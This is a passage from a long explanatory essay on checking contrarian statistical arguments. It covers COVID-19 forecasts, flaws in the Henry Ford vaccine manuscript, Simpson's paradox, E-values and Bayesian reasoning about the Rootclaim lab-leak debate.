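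The assumption about infections mattered most. A critic quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* pointed out at the time that about 20% of the people on the ship caught the virus. If 20% of Americans had caught it, the fatality rate behind the 10,000-death estimate would have implied about 198,000 deaths, close to what the 18 American specialists expected that week.

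Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, replied that the figure of 10,000 deaths was never a prediction. The essay had described two extremes, the other being tens of millions of deaths worldwide, to show how little anyone knew. The reply is partly fair, since the figure follows from assumptions that Ioannidis stated openly. But he wrote that he did "not espouse" the pessimistic extreme and didn't say the same of the optimistic one, so readers could reasonably conclude that he thought the optimistic one more likely. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the essay as a forecast.

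Ioannidis's next estimate was a real forecast, and it was wrong. On 9 April news outlets quoted him as saying that COVID-19 would probably kill fewer than 40,000 Americans "this season". Almost 22,000 had already died, including 1,921 that day, and at that rate the total would pass 40,000 in ten days. By 23 June it was about 116,000. Ioannidis admitted the mistake and called himself a fool for behaving "like an expert". He also blamed a broad official definition of COVID-19 deaths and the failure to protect nursing homes. Science-Based Medicine rejects the excuse about the definition, arguing that official figures were more likely to miss deaths than to exaggerate them.

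Ioannidis and colleagues also listed other people's failed forecasts, some of which missed by a wide margin. One model said that reopening Georgia could lead to more than 23,000 deaths within a month, and there were 896. But a list of failures, like a list of vindicated mavericks, leaves out the other results. In their June manuscript, they also listed a prediction by Ashish Jha of Harvard that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September, and noted that daily deaths had since fallen, but the total did pass 200,000 that month.

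### What a good forecast shows about causes

Someone who forecasts well can read trends and judge uncertainty, but may still be wrong about causes. In the invented coffee study, an insurer could use coffee drinking to predict illness, but giving up coffee would help nobody. The Forecast Hub's most accurate models included some that represented how infections spread and others that mostly extended past patterns.

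Gu also used his model to estimate what would have happened if Americans had started social distancing a week earlier. His accurate forecasts only weakly support that estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened. His model also suggested that people in New York began keeping their distance around 14 March, before the state's formal stay-at-home order. If one analyst thinks the order reduced infections and another thinks people's own caution did, they may still make identical forecasts while both the order and the caution are in place.

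A forecast can test a causal claim when the rival explanations predict different results, as they did for autism diagnoses after manufacturers removed thimerosal from vaccines. The two analysts in New York could set up a similar test by each predicting, before the order ended, what would happen to infections if people stayed just as cautious without it.

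## How to check a contrarian statistical argument

Few contrarian analyses make a prediction that readers can simply wait for. Readers usually have to judge the argument from the figures in front of them, and five questions help:

1. Can someone else reproduce the figures?
2. Are the groups comparable, and did the researchers observe them equally closely?
3. How large a bias would it take to produce the result?
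4. What else would be true if the claim were right?
5. Did the analysts plan the analysis in advance?

All five apply to a study of childhood vaccines that Aaron Siri, a lawyer and ally of Kennedy, presented at a US Senate hearing on 9 September 2025. The chairman, Senator Ron Johnson (2025), called it "high-quality" and "suspiciously withheld". Lamerato, Chatfield and colleagues at Henry Ford Health, a hospital network in Detroit, finished the manuscript in 2020 but never sent it to a journal. *Impact of Childhood Vaccination on Short and Long-Term Chronic Health Outcomes* compared 16,511 children who had received at least one vaccine with 1,957 who had received none. The hazard ratio for developing a chronic condition, such as asthma or a developmental disorder, was 2.53 (confidence interval 2.16 to 2.96). The paper estimated that 57% of vaccinated children and 17% of unvaccinated children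 would have such a condition within ten years.

### Reproducing the figures

A reader without the children's records can still check whether the manuscript's numbers are consistent, and some aren't. Lamerato and colleagues report 4,732 vaccinated children with a chronic condition, at a rate of 277 per million patient-years. That would require about 17 million years of observation, or roughly a thousand years per child. The rates make sense only if they are per million patient-days. They also say that the middle half of vaccinated children had between 2 and 28 vaccinations, but their table shows that only a fifth had ten or fewer, so the 2 can't be right (12 would fit). For autoimmune disease, the abstract gives a hazard ratio of 4.79, but a table gives 5.96.

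These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the draft carefully, but they don't undermine the main result. The wrong unit affects both groups equally, so the ratio between them stays the same. A reader would be right to dismiss the study, but not because of these mistakes.

How far back a check goes also matters. In August 2021 Jeffrey Morris, a biostatistician at the University of Pennsylvania, analysed Israeli figures on severe COVID-19. In *COVID and Simpson's Paradox*, the American blogger Campbell got the same answers from Morris's counts. But the Israeli government's web page was in Hebrew, and Campbell trusted Morris to have copied the counts correctly. His check therefore confirmed Morris's arithmetic but not the data.

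### Comparing like with like

On 15 August 2021, Israel had 515 patients with severe COVID-19 in the counts Morris used, and 301 of them (58%) were fully vaccinated. That share means little by itself, because about 81% of Israelis aged 12 and over were vaccinated. If everyone had been vaccinated, every patient would have been too. Many people still took the 58% as a sign that the vaccine had stopped working.

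Vaccine effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk is lower among vaccinated people:

effectiveness = 1 − (risk if vaccinated ÷ risk if unvaccinated)

The counts below come from Mind Matters' *COVID-19, Bayes’ Rule, and Simpson’s paradox* (2021).

| Age | Vaccinated people | Severe cases | Unvaccinated people | Severe cases | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3,501,118 | 11 (0.3 per 100,000) | 1,116,834 | 43 (3.9 per 100,000) | 91.8% |
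| 50 and over | 2,133,516 | 290 (13.6 per 100,000) | 186,078 | 171 (91.9 per 100,000) | 85.2% |
| Everyone | 5,634,634 | 301 (5.3 per 100,000) | 1,302,912 | 214 (16.4 per 100,000) | 67.5% |

The vaccine was at least 85% effective in each age group but appears only 67.5% effective overall because vaccinated people were older on average, and older people were at much higher risk. About 38% of vaccinated people were 50 or over, compared with 14% of unvaccinated people, and among the unvaccinated, the older group's risk was 24 times the younger group's. We can correct for this by calculating the risk the unvaccinated would have faced with the same mix of ages as the vaccinated, which is 0.38 × 91.9 + 0.62 × 3.9, or about 37 per 100,000. The risk among the vaccinated was 5.3 per 100,000, so the vaccine's effectiveness after this correction is about 86%.

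This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data weakens, disappears or reverses when an analyst divides the data into groups. Some people reserve the name for a reversal, which didn't happen in the Israeli data but did in English data from the same summer. Another of Morris's posts, *Simpson's paradox strikes again* (2021), discusses figures showing that 0.86% of fully vaccinated people with a confirmed infection died, compared with 0.17% of the unvaccinated. But most of the unvaccinated cases were in younger people. Among infected people aged 50 and over, about 2% of the vaccinated died, compared with 6% of the unvaccinated.

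Dividing the population once may not be enough. Morris (2021), in *What do new Israeli data say about effect of vaccines & boosters*, went on to analyse deaths over the following weeks and found an overall effectiveness of 13.7%. Splitting the population at age 60 raised the figure for vaccinated people under 60 who hadn't had a booster to about 67%. The unvaccinated under-60s still included some 2.2 million children under 12, who couldn't get the vaccine and almost never died of the disease. Removing them raised the figure to 89%.

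Even after these corrections, the Israeli figures are rough. Many unvaccinated people had some protection from an earlier COVID-19 infection, which would make the vaccine look weaker than it was. But a commenter on Gelman's post *Coronavirus and Simpson’s paradox* suggested that some elderly people had refused the vaccine because they were frail, which would make it look stronger than it was.

Splitting the data into groups is sometimes a mistake. Yerushalmy went wrong by comparing babies of equal birth weight, because smoking affects birth weight. Vaccination can't change anyone's age, so splitting by age doesn't create that problem.

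### Equal chances of a diagnosis

The Henry Ford groups also differed at birth. For example, 6% of vaccinated children were premature, compared with 2% of the unvaccinated. Such differences explain very little of the result, though critics often begin with them. When Lamerato and colleagues adjusted for sex, race, prematurity and other birth characteristics, the hazard ratio fell only from 2.59 to 2.54. They had no information on family income, diet or pollution, which could matter more.

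A bigger problem is that the researchers had far more opportunity to find illness in the vaccinated children. They followed half of the vaccinated children for more than 970 days, but half of the unvaccinated children for less than 461 days. Morris (2025) points out in *Trust science* that only a quarter of the unvaccinated children remained in the study past age three, and that doctors mostly diagnose asthma, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and learning problems after age five. Vaccinated children also averaged seven medical visits a year, compared with two for unvaccinated children.

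Jake Scott, an infectious disease physician at Stanford who testified at the hearing, told Michigan Public (*Henry Ford Health didn't publish a vaccine study*, 2025) that the study was really measuring "who had more opportunity to be diagnosed". Unequal diagnosis could produce a difference between the groups even if vaccines had no effect. Suppose 20% of children in both groups have a chronic condition. If doctors record 75% of the cases among vaccinated children but only 30% among unvaccinated children, the recorded rates will be 15% and 6%, a ratio of 2.5.

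The study's defenders say the researchers dealt with these objections. *Is the Extensive US Vaccine Schedule Harmful?*, a favourable assessment, rates the manuscript as above average and notes that the researchers were surprised by their results and tested them in several ways. The defenders have a point about the length of follow-up. The researchers used a Cox model, which compares children who have been observed for the same length of time. Observation began at birth, so the children being compared were also the same age. A shorter average follow-up would therefore not produce a high hazard ratio unless the families who left differed in some relevant way from those who stayed. The researchers also repeated the analysis with children enrolled for at least one, three and five years, and the hazard ratio rose to 2.84, 3.48 and 4.05. But we would also expect the gap to grow if vaccinated children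 simply had more check-ups at the ages when doctors diagnose these conditions.

The defence is much weaker on medical visits. Lamerato and colleagues argue that parents take a child with asthma to a doctor whether or not they vaccinate, and they report that unvaccinated children with a chronic condition averaged almost five visits a year. But vaccinated children averaged seven, healthy ones included. Excluding children who had never had a visit lowered the hazard ratio from 2.54 to 1.87. This crude correction removed more than two-fifths of the excess risk, even though the remaining vaccinated children presumably still saw doctors more often than the unvaccinated ones. A better test would have compared children with similar numbers of routine check-ups.

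### How large a bias would have to be

Almost any observational study has some bias, so a critic should also show that the bias is large enough to matter. The classic example is the reply to Fisher, who thought a gene might both make people want to smoke and give them lung cancer. Fisher had some evidence that genes affect smoking, since identical twins were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins.

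In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues worked out what such a gene would have to be like. Suppose that smoking is harmless and the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. If people without the gene have a risk of r, the average risks are

smokers: r × (1 + p₁(g − 1))

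non-smokers: r × (1 + p₀(g − 1))

Dividing the first by the second gives the relative risk that researchers would see:

RR = (1 + p₁(g − 1)) / (1 + p₀(g − 1))

If the gene is more common among smokers, this ratio rises as g increases, but it can never exceed p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so to explain this, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and at most a ninth of non-smokers could have it. The gene would also have to multiply the risk at least ninefold, and unless it multiplied the risk by far more than that, it would have to be implausibly common among smokers and rare among non-smokers. For example, a gene that raised the risk tenfold would have to be present in at least 89% of smokers and at most about 1% of non-smokers.

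Cornfield and colleagues had not ruled out a gene that caused both smoking and lung cancer, but after 1959 it was no longer enough to say that there might be one. In 2008 geneticists found variants linked to both heavy smoking and lung cancer. Each copy raises the risk of cancer by about 30%, which is far too little to explain why smokers get lung cancer so much more often than nonsmokers.

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding turned Cornfield's reasoning into a general measure, the E-value, in 2017. Suppose a confounding factor is a times as common among exposed people and multiplies the risk of disease by b. It has the greatest effect if every exposed person has it, and the relative risk it produces is then

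ab / (a + b − 1)

In the invented coffee study, smoking was three times as common among coffee drinkers as among non-drinkers, and it multiplied the risk by five. Smoking could therefore have produced a relative risk of at most 15/7, or about 2.1, and it produced 2.

The E-value is the answer when a and b are equal. Calling both of them E and setting E²/(2E − 1) equal to the observed relative risk gives

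E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

| Observed relative risk | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 17.5 |

To explain away a relative risk of 9, a factor would have to be 17.5 times as common among the exposed and raise the risk 17.5 times. (Cornfield's figure of nine is lower because it sets no limit on how much the gene raises the risk.) For a relative risk of 1.3, typical of diet studies, a factor that is twice as common among the exposed and roughly doubles the risk would be enough. Income or exercise could easily meet both conditions, so critics of small risks often have a reasonable case. They still need to say what the factor is. Several modest factors can also combine to have the same effect as a strong one.

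Lamerato and colleagues roughly follow Cornfield's argument when they say some of their hazard ratios are too large for unidentified confounders to be a great concern. Their main result has an E-value of about 4.5, or about 3.2 with the correction VanderWeele and Ding recommend for common diseases. No known difference between the families is obviously that strong. But the E-value covers only confounding, not unequal diagnosis, where the children may be equally sick and only the records differ.

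### Looking for other consequences

A true claim usually has consequences beyond the result that made it famous. Researchers can use a negative control, which means looking for an effect where there shouldn't be one. For example, blood pressure medicine shouldn't prevent car accidents. If people who take it have fewer accidents, they probably differ from other people in some way that could also affect their hearts.

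Lamerato and colleagues used cancer as a negative control because they had no reason to expect vaccines to cause it. The hazard ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.59, and they took this as a sign that confounding hadn't distorted their other results. But a negative control is useful only if the suspected bias would affect it too, and a child with cancer is likely to see a doctor even if the parents avoid routine check-ups.

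The cancer figures also look wrong. The manuscript lists 169 cases among vaccinated children, which works out to about 250 per 100,000 a year. The normal rate in American children is about 20. Most of the 169 probably didn't have cancer, and the category may include harmless growths or codes that doctors entered while ordering tests.

Ear infections make a better control, though the Henry Ford study didn't use them as one. Most get better without treatment, so the number recorded depends heavily on how readily parents see a doctor. In trials, vaccines against pneumococcal bacteria have reduced ear infections slightly or not at all. Yet the study's hazard ratio for ear infections was 7.0. The simplest explanation is that vaccinated children were much more likely to have their ear infections recorded. A weaker form of the same bias could account for the ratio of 2.5.

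The results for ADHD point the same way. The researchers found 262 cases among vaccinated children and none among the unvaccinated. If vaccines caused nearly all ADHD, unvaccinated children elsewhere would rarely have it, but it isn't rare among them. The study's finding of no link with autism is no more informative, because there were only 24 cases among more than 18,000 children. *Why the Henry Ford Study Could Not Have Detected Association of Vaccines* calculates that this is nearly twenty times lower than the national rate. The hazard ratio was 0.62, with a confidence interval of 0.10 to 3.69. People who reject the rest of the study shouldn't cite this part as evidence that vaccines are safe.

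A dose-response test asks whether more exposure goes with more disease. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors in the 1950s and reported these death rates from lung cancer:

| Tobacco smoked per day | Deaths per 1,000 men a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 1 to 14 grams | 0.47 |
| 15 to 24 grams | 0.86 |
| 25 grams or more | 1.66 |

The heaviest smokers had about 24 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. By Cornfield's reasoning, Fisher's gene would have to be at least 24 times as common among the heaviest smokers as among non-smokers, and steadily more common the more people smoked. This is possible, since a gene could affect how much people smoke, but the requirement makes Fisher's explanation harder to believe.

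Lamerato and colleagues knew how many injections each child had received but didn't analyse the number. A simple dose-response test of their data might have misled anyway, because children accumulate more vaccines and more diagnoses the longer they stay in a health plan and the more often they visit doctors. The Danish study of aluminium in vaccines was a fairer test because it compared children by the amount of aluminium they had received, and it found no link with asthma or autoimmune diseases. The Henry Ford manuscript itself cites a German survey that asked parents about their children's health and found no link between vaccination and asthma or eczema, though very few of the children were unvaccinated.

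Fisher used this kind of test against the epidemiologists. If smoke causes lung cancer, people who inhale it should be at greater risk, yet Doll and Hill had found in 1950 that smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other patients to say they inhaled. The objection was fair but weaker than it looked. People are poor judges of how deeply they inhale, and large American studies later found higher death rates among smokers who said they inhaled deeply.

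Studies of twins eventually provided the most direct test of Fisher's theory. If a gene explained the link between smoking and lung cancer, a smoker should be no more likely to get the disease than an identical twin who didn't smoke. Using Nordic records, Jacob Hjelmborg and colleagues reported in 2017 that the twin who smoked had about five times the risk.

### Planning in advance

In 2016 the television producer Del Bigtree challenged Marcus Zervos, one of the Henry Ford researchers, to compare vaccinated and unvaccinated children and publish the results whatever they were, according to a press release in Starkville Daily News (2025). Bigtree runs the Informed Consent Action Network, a group that campaigns against vaccine mandates and later made a film about the study. A promise to publish whatever the results is a good safeguard against selective publication, but it doesn't stop researchers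 from trying several analyses. The manuscript mentions ethics board approval but no published analysis plan. The researchers had many ways to define the main outcome, which combined 11 categories of illness and left out eczema and ear infections.

The lack of a plan is a minor fault here. Searching through many analyses can turn up a striking result in a small subgroup, as in Hooker's reanalysis of the Atlanta data, but it is unlikely to produce a hazard ratio of 2.5 with a narrow confidence interval in a sample of 18,000. Unequal diagnosis would have produced much the same ratio even with every step published in advance.

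The two sides also disagree about why the study was never published, though the reason doesn't affect whether its comparison was fair. Brownstone Institute's sympathetic article *Inside the Henry Ford Vaccine Controversy* (2025) recounts Siri telling the Senate that the researchers feared for their jobs. In hidden-camera footage, Zervos calls it a good study and says that anyone who published something like it "might as well retire". Henry Ford Health's *Debunking the Top Myths Around Viral “Vaccine Study”* (2025) says that the first internal review found serious flaws and the authors abandoned the draft. Both accounts could be partly true. If hospitals check unwelcome results more strictly than welcome ones, the published literature will look more favourable to vaccines than it should.

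### The same checks on orthodox studies

Applying these checks only to contrarian studies would miss the faults in orthodox ones, some of which fail badly. For years, observational studies suggested that flu vaccination roughly halved elderly people's risk of dying in winter. This was suspicious, because flu causes only a small fraction of winter deaths. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues used deaths outside the flu season as a negative control in a study of about 72,000 older people in Washington state. The relative risk of death among vaccinated people was 0.56 during the season but 0.39 before it, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but studies of this kind couldn't show how many.

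Researchers in Israel avoided several of these problems when they tested Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains that they matched each newly vaccinated person with a similar unvaccinated person. If the unvaccinated person later got the vaccine, the researchers stopped following both members of the pair, which kept the periods of observation equal. As a negative control, they compared infection rates in the first 12 days after the first dose, before the vaccine could have had much effect, and found that the two groups had nearly the same rate.

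The 2019 Danish study of MMR and autism also does fairly well. The team largely repeated the design of the 2002 study with new children, which left them less freedom to pick a convenient analysis. If unvaccinated Danish children saw doctors less often, as unvaccinated children in Detroit did, the vaccine would have looked harmful, but the hazard ratio was 0.93.

Confounding could also have worked in the opposite direction and hidden a real risk. To make a true relative risk of 1.3 look like 0.93, it would have to lower the ratio by a factor of 1.4 (1.3/0.93), which corresponds to an E-value of about 2.1. An unmeasured confounder that strong is conceivable, although the team had adjusted for the most obvious candidate, an autistic sibling. For a fivefold risk, about the size of the rise in American autism diagnoses since 2000, the E-value would be about 10, and nobody has suggested a confounder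 that strong.

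## How to combine expert opinion and an argument into a probability

A reader who has checked a contrarian argument and found no flaw still has to decide how much to believe its conclusion. Bayes' rule gives an answer from three estimates: how likely the consensus was to be wrong, judged before the argument appeared; how often such an argument would look sound to the reader if the consensus is wrong; and how often it would if the consensus is right.

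Suppose the three estimates are 5%, 80% and 20%. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, which raises the chance that the consensus is wrong from 5% to about 17%.

The reader thinks the argument is sound but should still believe that the consensus is probably right. The probability that the critic is right depends heavily on the 20%, the chance that this reader would mistake a bad argument for a sound one. A specialist who mistakes only 5% of bad arguments for sound ones would put that probability at 46%, while someone who mistakes 60% of them would put it below 7%.

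### Seeing only the best argument

The calculation assumes that the reader came across the argument at random, but people mostly see arguments that others found impressive enough to pass on. Suppose ten people independently try to make a case against the consensus, and the reader sees only the best attempt. The chance that at least one attempt looks sound is 1 − 0.2¹⁰, or nearly 100%, if the consensus is wrong, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if it is right. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1, and the probability that the consensus is wrong rises only from 5% to 5.6%.

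| Starting chance that the consensus is wrong | One argument, met at random | Best of three | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 17% | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 50% | 34% | 22% |

Real attempts are rarely independent, because critics use the same data and read one another, so ten critics may amount to only three or four separate attempts. The critic's skill also helps. For the specialist, the best of ten arguments would still have a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, which would raise a probability of 5% to 12%.

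The blog post *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how this selection works. Many of the blogger's friends believed that education has no benefits because they had read a lively book by the economist Bryan Caplan, while hardly anyone had read the dull literature review that found large benefits. The blogger says that contrarian cases turned out to be weak whenever he looked into them, but this is one person's impression of a handful of disputes.

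In a 2022 article for Econlib, Sumner, the economist whose views on Japan Yudkowsky adopted, compares the problem to an auction. When ten oil companies bid for the same seabed, the winner is usually the one that most overestimated the seabed's value, so a sensible company bids less than its estimate. A reader should discount the most persuasive of many arguments for the same reason.

A better remedy is to look for the attempts that failed. A reader who could see all ten could count how many look sound. We'd expect about two if the consensus were right and about eight if it were wrong.

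### Choosing the starting figure

The chance that a consensus is wrong can differ greatly from the share of experts who dissent. If 95% of experts agree, the chance of error may be far below 5% if they reached their views fairly independently, or far above it if they all rely on one flawed method. Asking experts for a probability is better, as is checking how often similar beliefs have turned out to be wrong. The medical reversals suggest an error rate of roughly 13% to 24% for established treatments that researchers chose to test. The rate should be much lower for a belief that several kinds of evidence support.

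The age of the claim matters too. A commenter on *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* pointed out that a contrarian who is both right and articulate tends to persuade people, so the view stops being contrarian. Suppose 70% of true contrarian claims and 5% of false ones win over the experts within ten years (invented figures). The fact that a claim is still contrarian after ten years then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.95, or about a third, which lowers a 5% chance that the claim is true to 1.6%.

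The reader should write down the starting probability, whatever its source, before reading the argument. Otherwise it is easy to choose one that gives the desired answer.

### Counting the experts' replies once

Suppose experts read the argument and reject it. They would do so 90% of the time if the consensus is right and perhaps 30% of the time if it is wrong, since experts can be stubborn. The likelihood ratio is a third, which lowers the reader's probability that the consensus is wrong from 17% to 6.6%.

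This works only if the 5% dates from before the experts saw the argument. If it came from a survey of experts who already knew the argument, it already reflects their rejection. Dividing the odds by three would then give 1.7% and count the rejection twice. A reader can make the opposite mistake by multiplying those odds by four for an argument the experts have already weighed. Most contrarian arguments are old enough that the experts may already have seen them. Several experts who repeat the same rebuttal should also count as roughly one reply.

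### The chance that the argument is flawed

Some critics skip these steps and offer a calculation that seems to settle the matter. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a reader should not take such a number at face value. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability if the argument is watertight. The theory, the model or the arithmetic may be wrong, so the full calculation is

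P(claim) = P(claim | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(claim | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Ord and colleagues wrote about reassuring calculations by experts. Their test case was the risk that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a catastrophe. If physicists put a risk at one in 100 million but one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, the stated figure is a poor guide to the true risk.

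The formula also applies to contrarian arguments. Suppose a critic calculates that the consensus has only a one in a million chance of being right. A reader thinks there is a 13% chance that the calculation is sound, and would be 95% confident in the consensus if the calculation were flawed. The chance that the consensus is right is then 0.13 × 0.000001 + 0.87 × 0.95, or about 83%. It would still be about 83% if the critic had calculated a one in a thousand chance.

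These inputs match the first example, where the reader ended with a 17% chance that the consensus was wrong. Someone who accepts that answer therefore believes that the argument probably has a flaw, even though they can't find one.

### Arguments a reader cannot rebut

Alexander defends this attitude in his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously right, and the replies to them, which convinced him too. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history and should ignore how convincing they seemed. False arguments looked sound to him as often as true ones, so the likelihood ratio for a convincing argument was 1, and he was right to stay with the historians.

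One objection to this rule is that someone who always followed it would keep whatever they happened to believe first and could never be argued out of a mistake. A cult member could use it to dismiss every criticism of the cult's leader, and a doctor in 1950 could have used it to ignore the first studies of smoking.

But the likelihood ratio is 1 only for readers with no skill, and readers can test their skill by studying old disputes whose outcome is now known, guessing who was right and counting their correct guesses. Laypeople who judged psychology findings from short descriptions achieved a ratio of about 1.4, which is low but not useless. A person with no skill can still change their mind when experts do, or when a prediction fails. The objection is strongest for people who have chosen their authorities badly, because they need some other reason to doubt those authorities.

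Sumner offers a more usable version of the rule. If he read a critique of evolution that he couldn't answer, he would still reject it, because about 99% of scientists accept evolution and presumably have reasons he hasn't heard. He would take a critic of climate science more seriously if the critic also explained why mainstream climatologists reject the argument and why they are wrong to. A reader who follows this rule looks for more information instead of dismissing the argument, and is harder to fool.

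An argument also has to be stronger when its claim is less probable to begin with. The philosopher David Thorstad defends Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. A claim that starts at one in a million needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to reach 50%. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, criticises Robin Hanson for giving substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings involve amazing devices built by secret groups on Earth or beyond it. Hanson pointed to over 100,000 reports since 1940, at least 1,000 of them both dramatic and hard to explain. Thorstad objects that Hanson asserts without argument that ordinary error can't account for most of these. Selecting the most baffling cases from so many reports makes the problem worse. If one report in 100 is a mistake that nobody can later untangle, we would expect about 1,000 baffling cases even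 if no such devices existed.

In Thorstad's other example, Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan, the maxim applies only to the claim that the bank's policy had cost trillions of dollars, because prominent economists had also criticised the bank. The maxim doesn't specify which claims are extraordinary, so a reader still has to choose a starting probability.

### The Rootclaim debate

The origin of COVID-19 is a good test of the method because several people have published every number they used. Most virologists who study the question think the virus passed to people from animals, probably at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where traders sold live wildlife. The main alternative is a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. In polling Alexander cites, 66% of Americans believed in a lab leak and 16% in a natural origin.

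Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, a project that tries to settle public disputes by giving each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio and multiplying them. It favoured a lab leak, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions. Peter Miller, who describes himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, accepted. They agreed on two judges: Will van Treuren, who had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Alexander (2024), in *Practically-A-Book Review*, recounts the 15-hour debate. (He held the stakes, for a fee of $1,000.)

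Miller relied mainly on the market, where the first officially confirmed patient and the next four were all vendors. Early cases clustered around it, miles from the institute. Wilf's side relied on the coincidence that the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, and on the virus's furin cleavage site, which lets a human enzyme cut the spike protein and makes the virus more infectious. No other known virus in its immediate family has one. In 2018 the institute and American partners had applied for money to add such sites to bat viruses, but the funder refused. Miller argued that the institute had no known virus similar enough to be turned into the one that causes COVID-19.

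Both judges decided for Miller in early 2024. Alexander moved from about 50% to 90% in favour of a natural origin.

### Which numbers caused the disagreement

The table groups the likelihood ratios that Alexander collected. A number above 1 favours a lab leak, and a number below 1 favours a natural origin.

| | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, including the location in Wuhan | 80 | 128 | 165 | 16 |
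| Evidence from the market | 2 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Two early strains of the virus | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| The virus's genome | 50 | 40 | 4.25 | 25 |
| Whether the institute could and would have made it | 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| Other evidence | 0.33 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Final odds | 530 to 1 for a leak | 1,300 to 1 against | 285 to 1 against | 17 to 1 against |

Wilf's starting odds were not the problem, since both judges began with odds even more favourable to a leak. He assumed one natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years and a 1.5% chance that it would begin in Wuhan, or 0.075% a year. If the institute was working on the virus, he put the chance of a leak at 15% and the chance that a leak would start a pandemic at 40%, which makes 6%. Dividing 6% by 0.075% gives odds of 80 to 1 in favour of a leak.

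The largest difference was over how likely a leaked virus was to turn up first at the market. Wilf thought this half as likely after a leak as after a natural spillover (a ratio of 0.5), while Alexander used 0.002. Changing only that number in Alexander's calculation to Wilf's 0.5 moves the odds from 17 to 1 against a leak to about 15 to 1 in favour, or a 94% probability. Rootclaim made the same point in a reply that Alexander quotes in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, and said that the case for a natural origin depends entirely on this one factor.

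That is true of Alexander's calculation but not of Stansifer's. With Wilf's 0.5, van Treuren would have put the chance of a leak at 64%, and Stansifer would have put it at 43%. The judges also strongly doubted that the institute had the materials and skills to make the virus, and winning the argument about the market would not have removed that doubt.

### Wilf's objections

Miller put the chance that a leak would first appear at the market at one in 10,000, because about that share of Wuhan's people worked there. Wilf replied that such extreme odds are rarely credible outside well-understood subjects. A DNA match may have a one in a billion chance of occurring by coincidence, but laboratories mix up samples far more often than that. Ord and colleagues make the same point, and we can apply their formula here. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Miller's reasoning is flawed, and that if it is,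 a leak would have a one in ten chance of first appearing at the market, say because crowded, wet markets help the virus spread. The overall chance is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about one in 200.

Wilf added that Miller needed to compare his figure with the chance that a natural outbreak would start at that market, which isn't 100% either. Alexander put that chance at 25%. The ratio is then about 0.02, ten times the ratio Alexander used, so a small doubt about one step raises his calculated chance of a leak from 6% to 37%.

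Alexander accepted the principle but warned against taking it too far. Someone who listed 100 ways the sun might fail to rise tomorrow and humbly gave each a 1% chance would end up only 37% confident of a sunrise. He was not convinced by Wilf's specific reasons for thinking the market was likely to produce an early cluster. Wilf pointed to a later outbreak at a Beijing market that sold no suspect wildlife, but investigators had traced that outbreak to imported frozen salmon.

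Wilf also complained that he had already made his own numbers cautious, while Miller left his extreme. Wilf gave the furin cleavage site a factor of only about 20, although he thought he could have argued for a million. Wilf (2024), *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, says the judges could not decide between the two sides and arrived at "some average of the two". Mixing cautious and raw numbers would be a mistake, but both judges said the calculations only supplemented their ordinary reasoning, and van Treuren wrote that such methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity".

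Miller calculated odds of about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 against a leak, which nobody should believe. He multiplied some 20 factors as if they were independent, although a scientist who makes one odd choice in designing a virus is more likely to make another. Alexander later explained that Miller was mocking Wilf, who had mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 during the debate. Miller had expected only that a smart, unbiased judge who saw all the evidence would be about 80% likely to vote for a natural origin.

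The economist Andrew Levin later used the same kind of method and got the opposite result. In *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2025), he multiplied factors of 2.3, 20, 27 and 12 to get odds of 14,900 to 1 for a lab leak. The 12 came from the pattern of cases among the market's vendors, which Miller had treated as his best evidence against a leak. In the comments on Gelman's post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), Michael Weissman, who favours a lab leak, noted that Levin had tested only the theory that the virus spilled over at the market, though it could have reached people from animals in some other way.

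Levin's odds and Stansifer's can't both be right, so at least one careful analyst made a serious mistake. Before examining the calculations, a reader has no good reason to give either one more than about an even chance of being sound, and with that much doubt about the method, the exact size of the odds hardly matters.

### What other experts and agencies think

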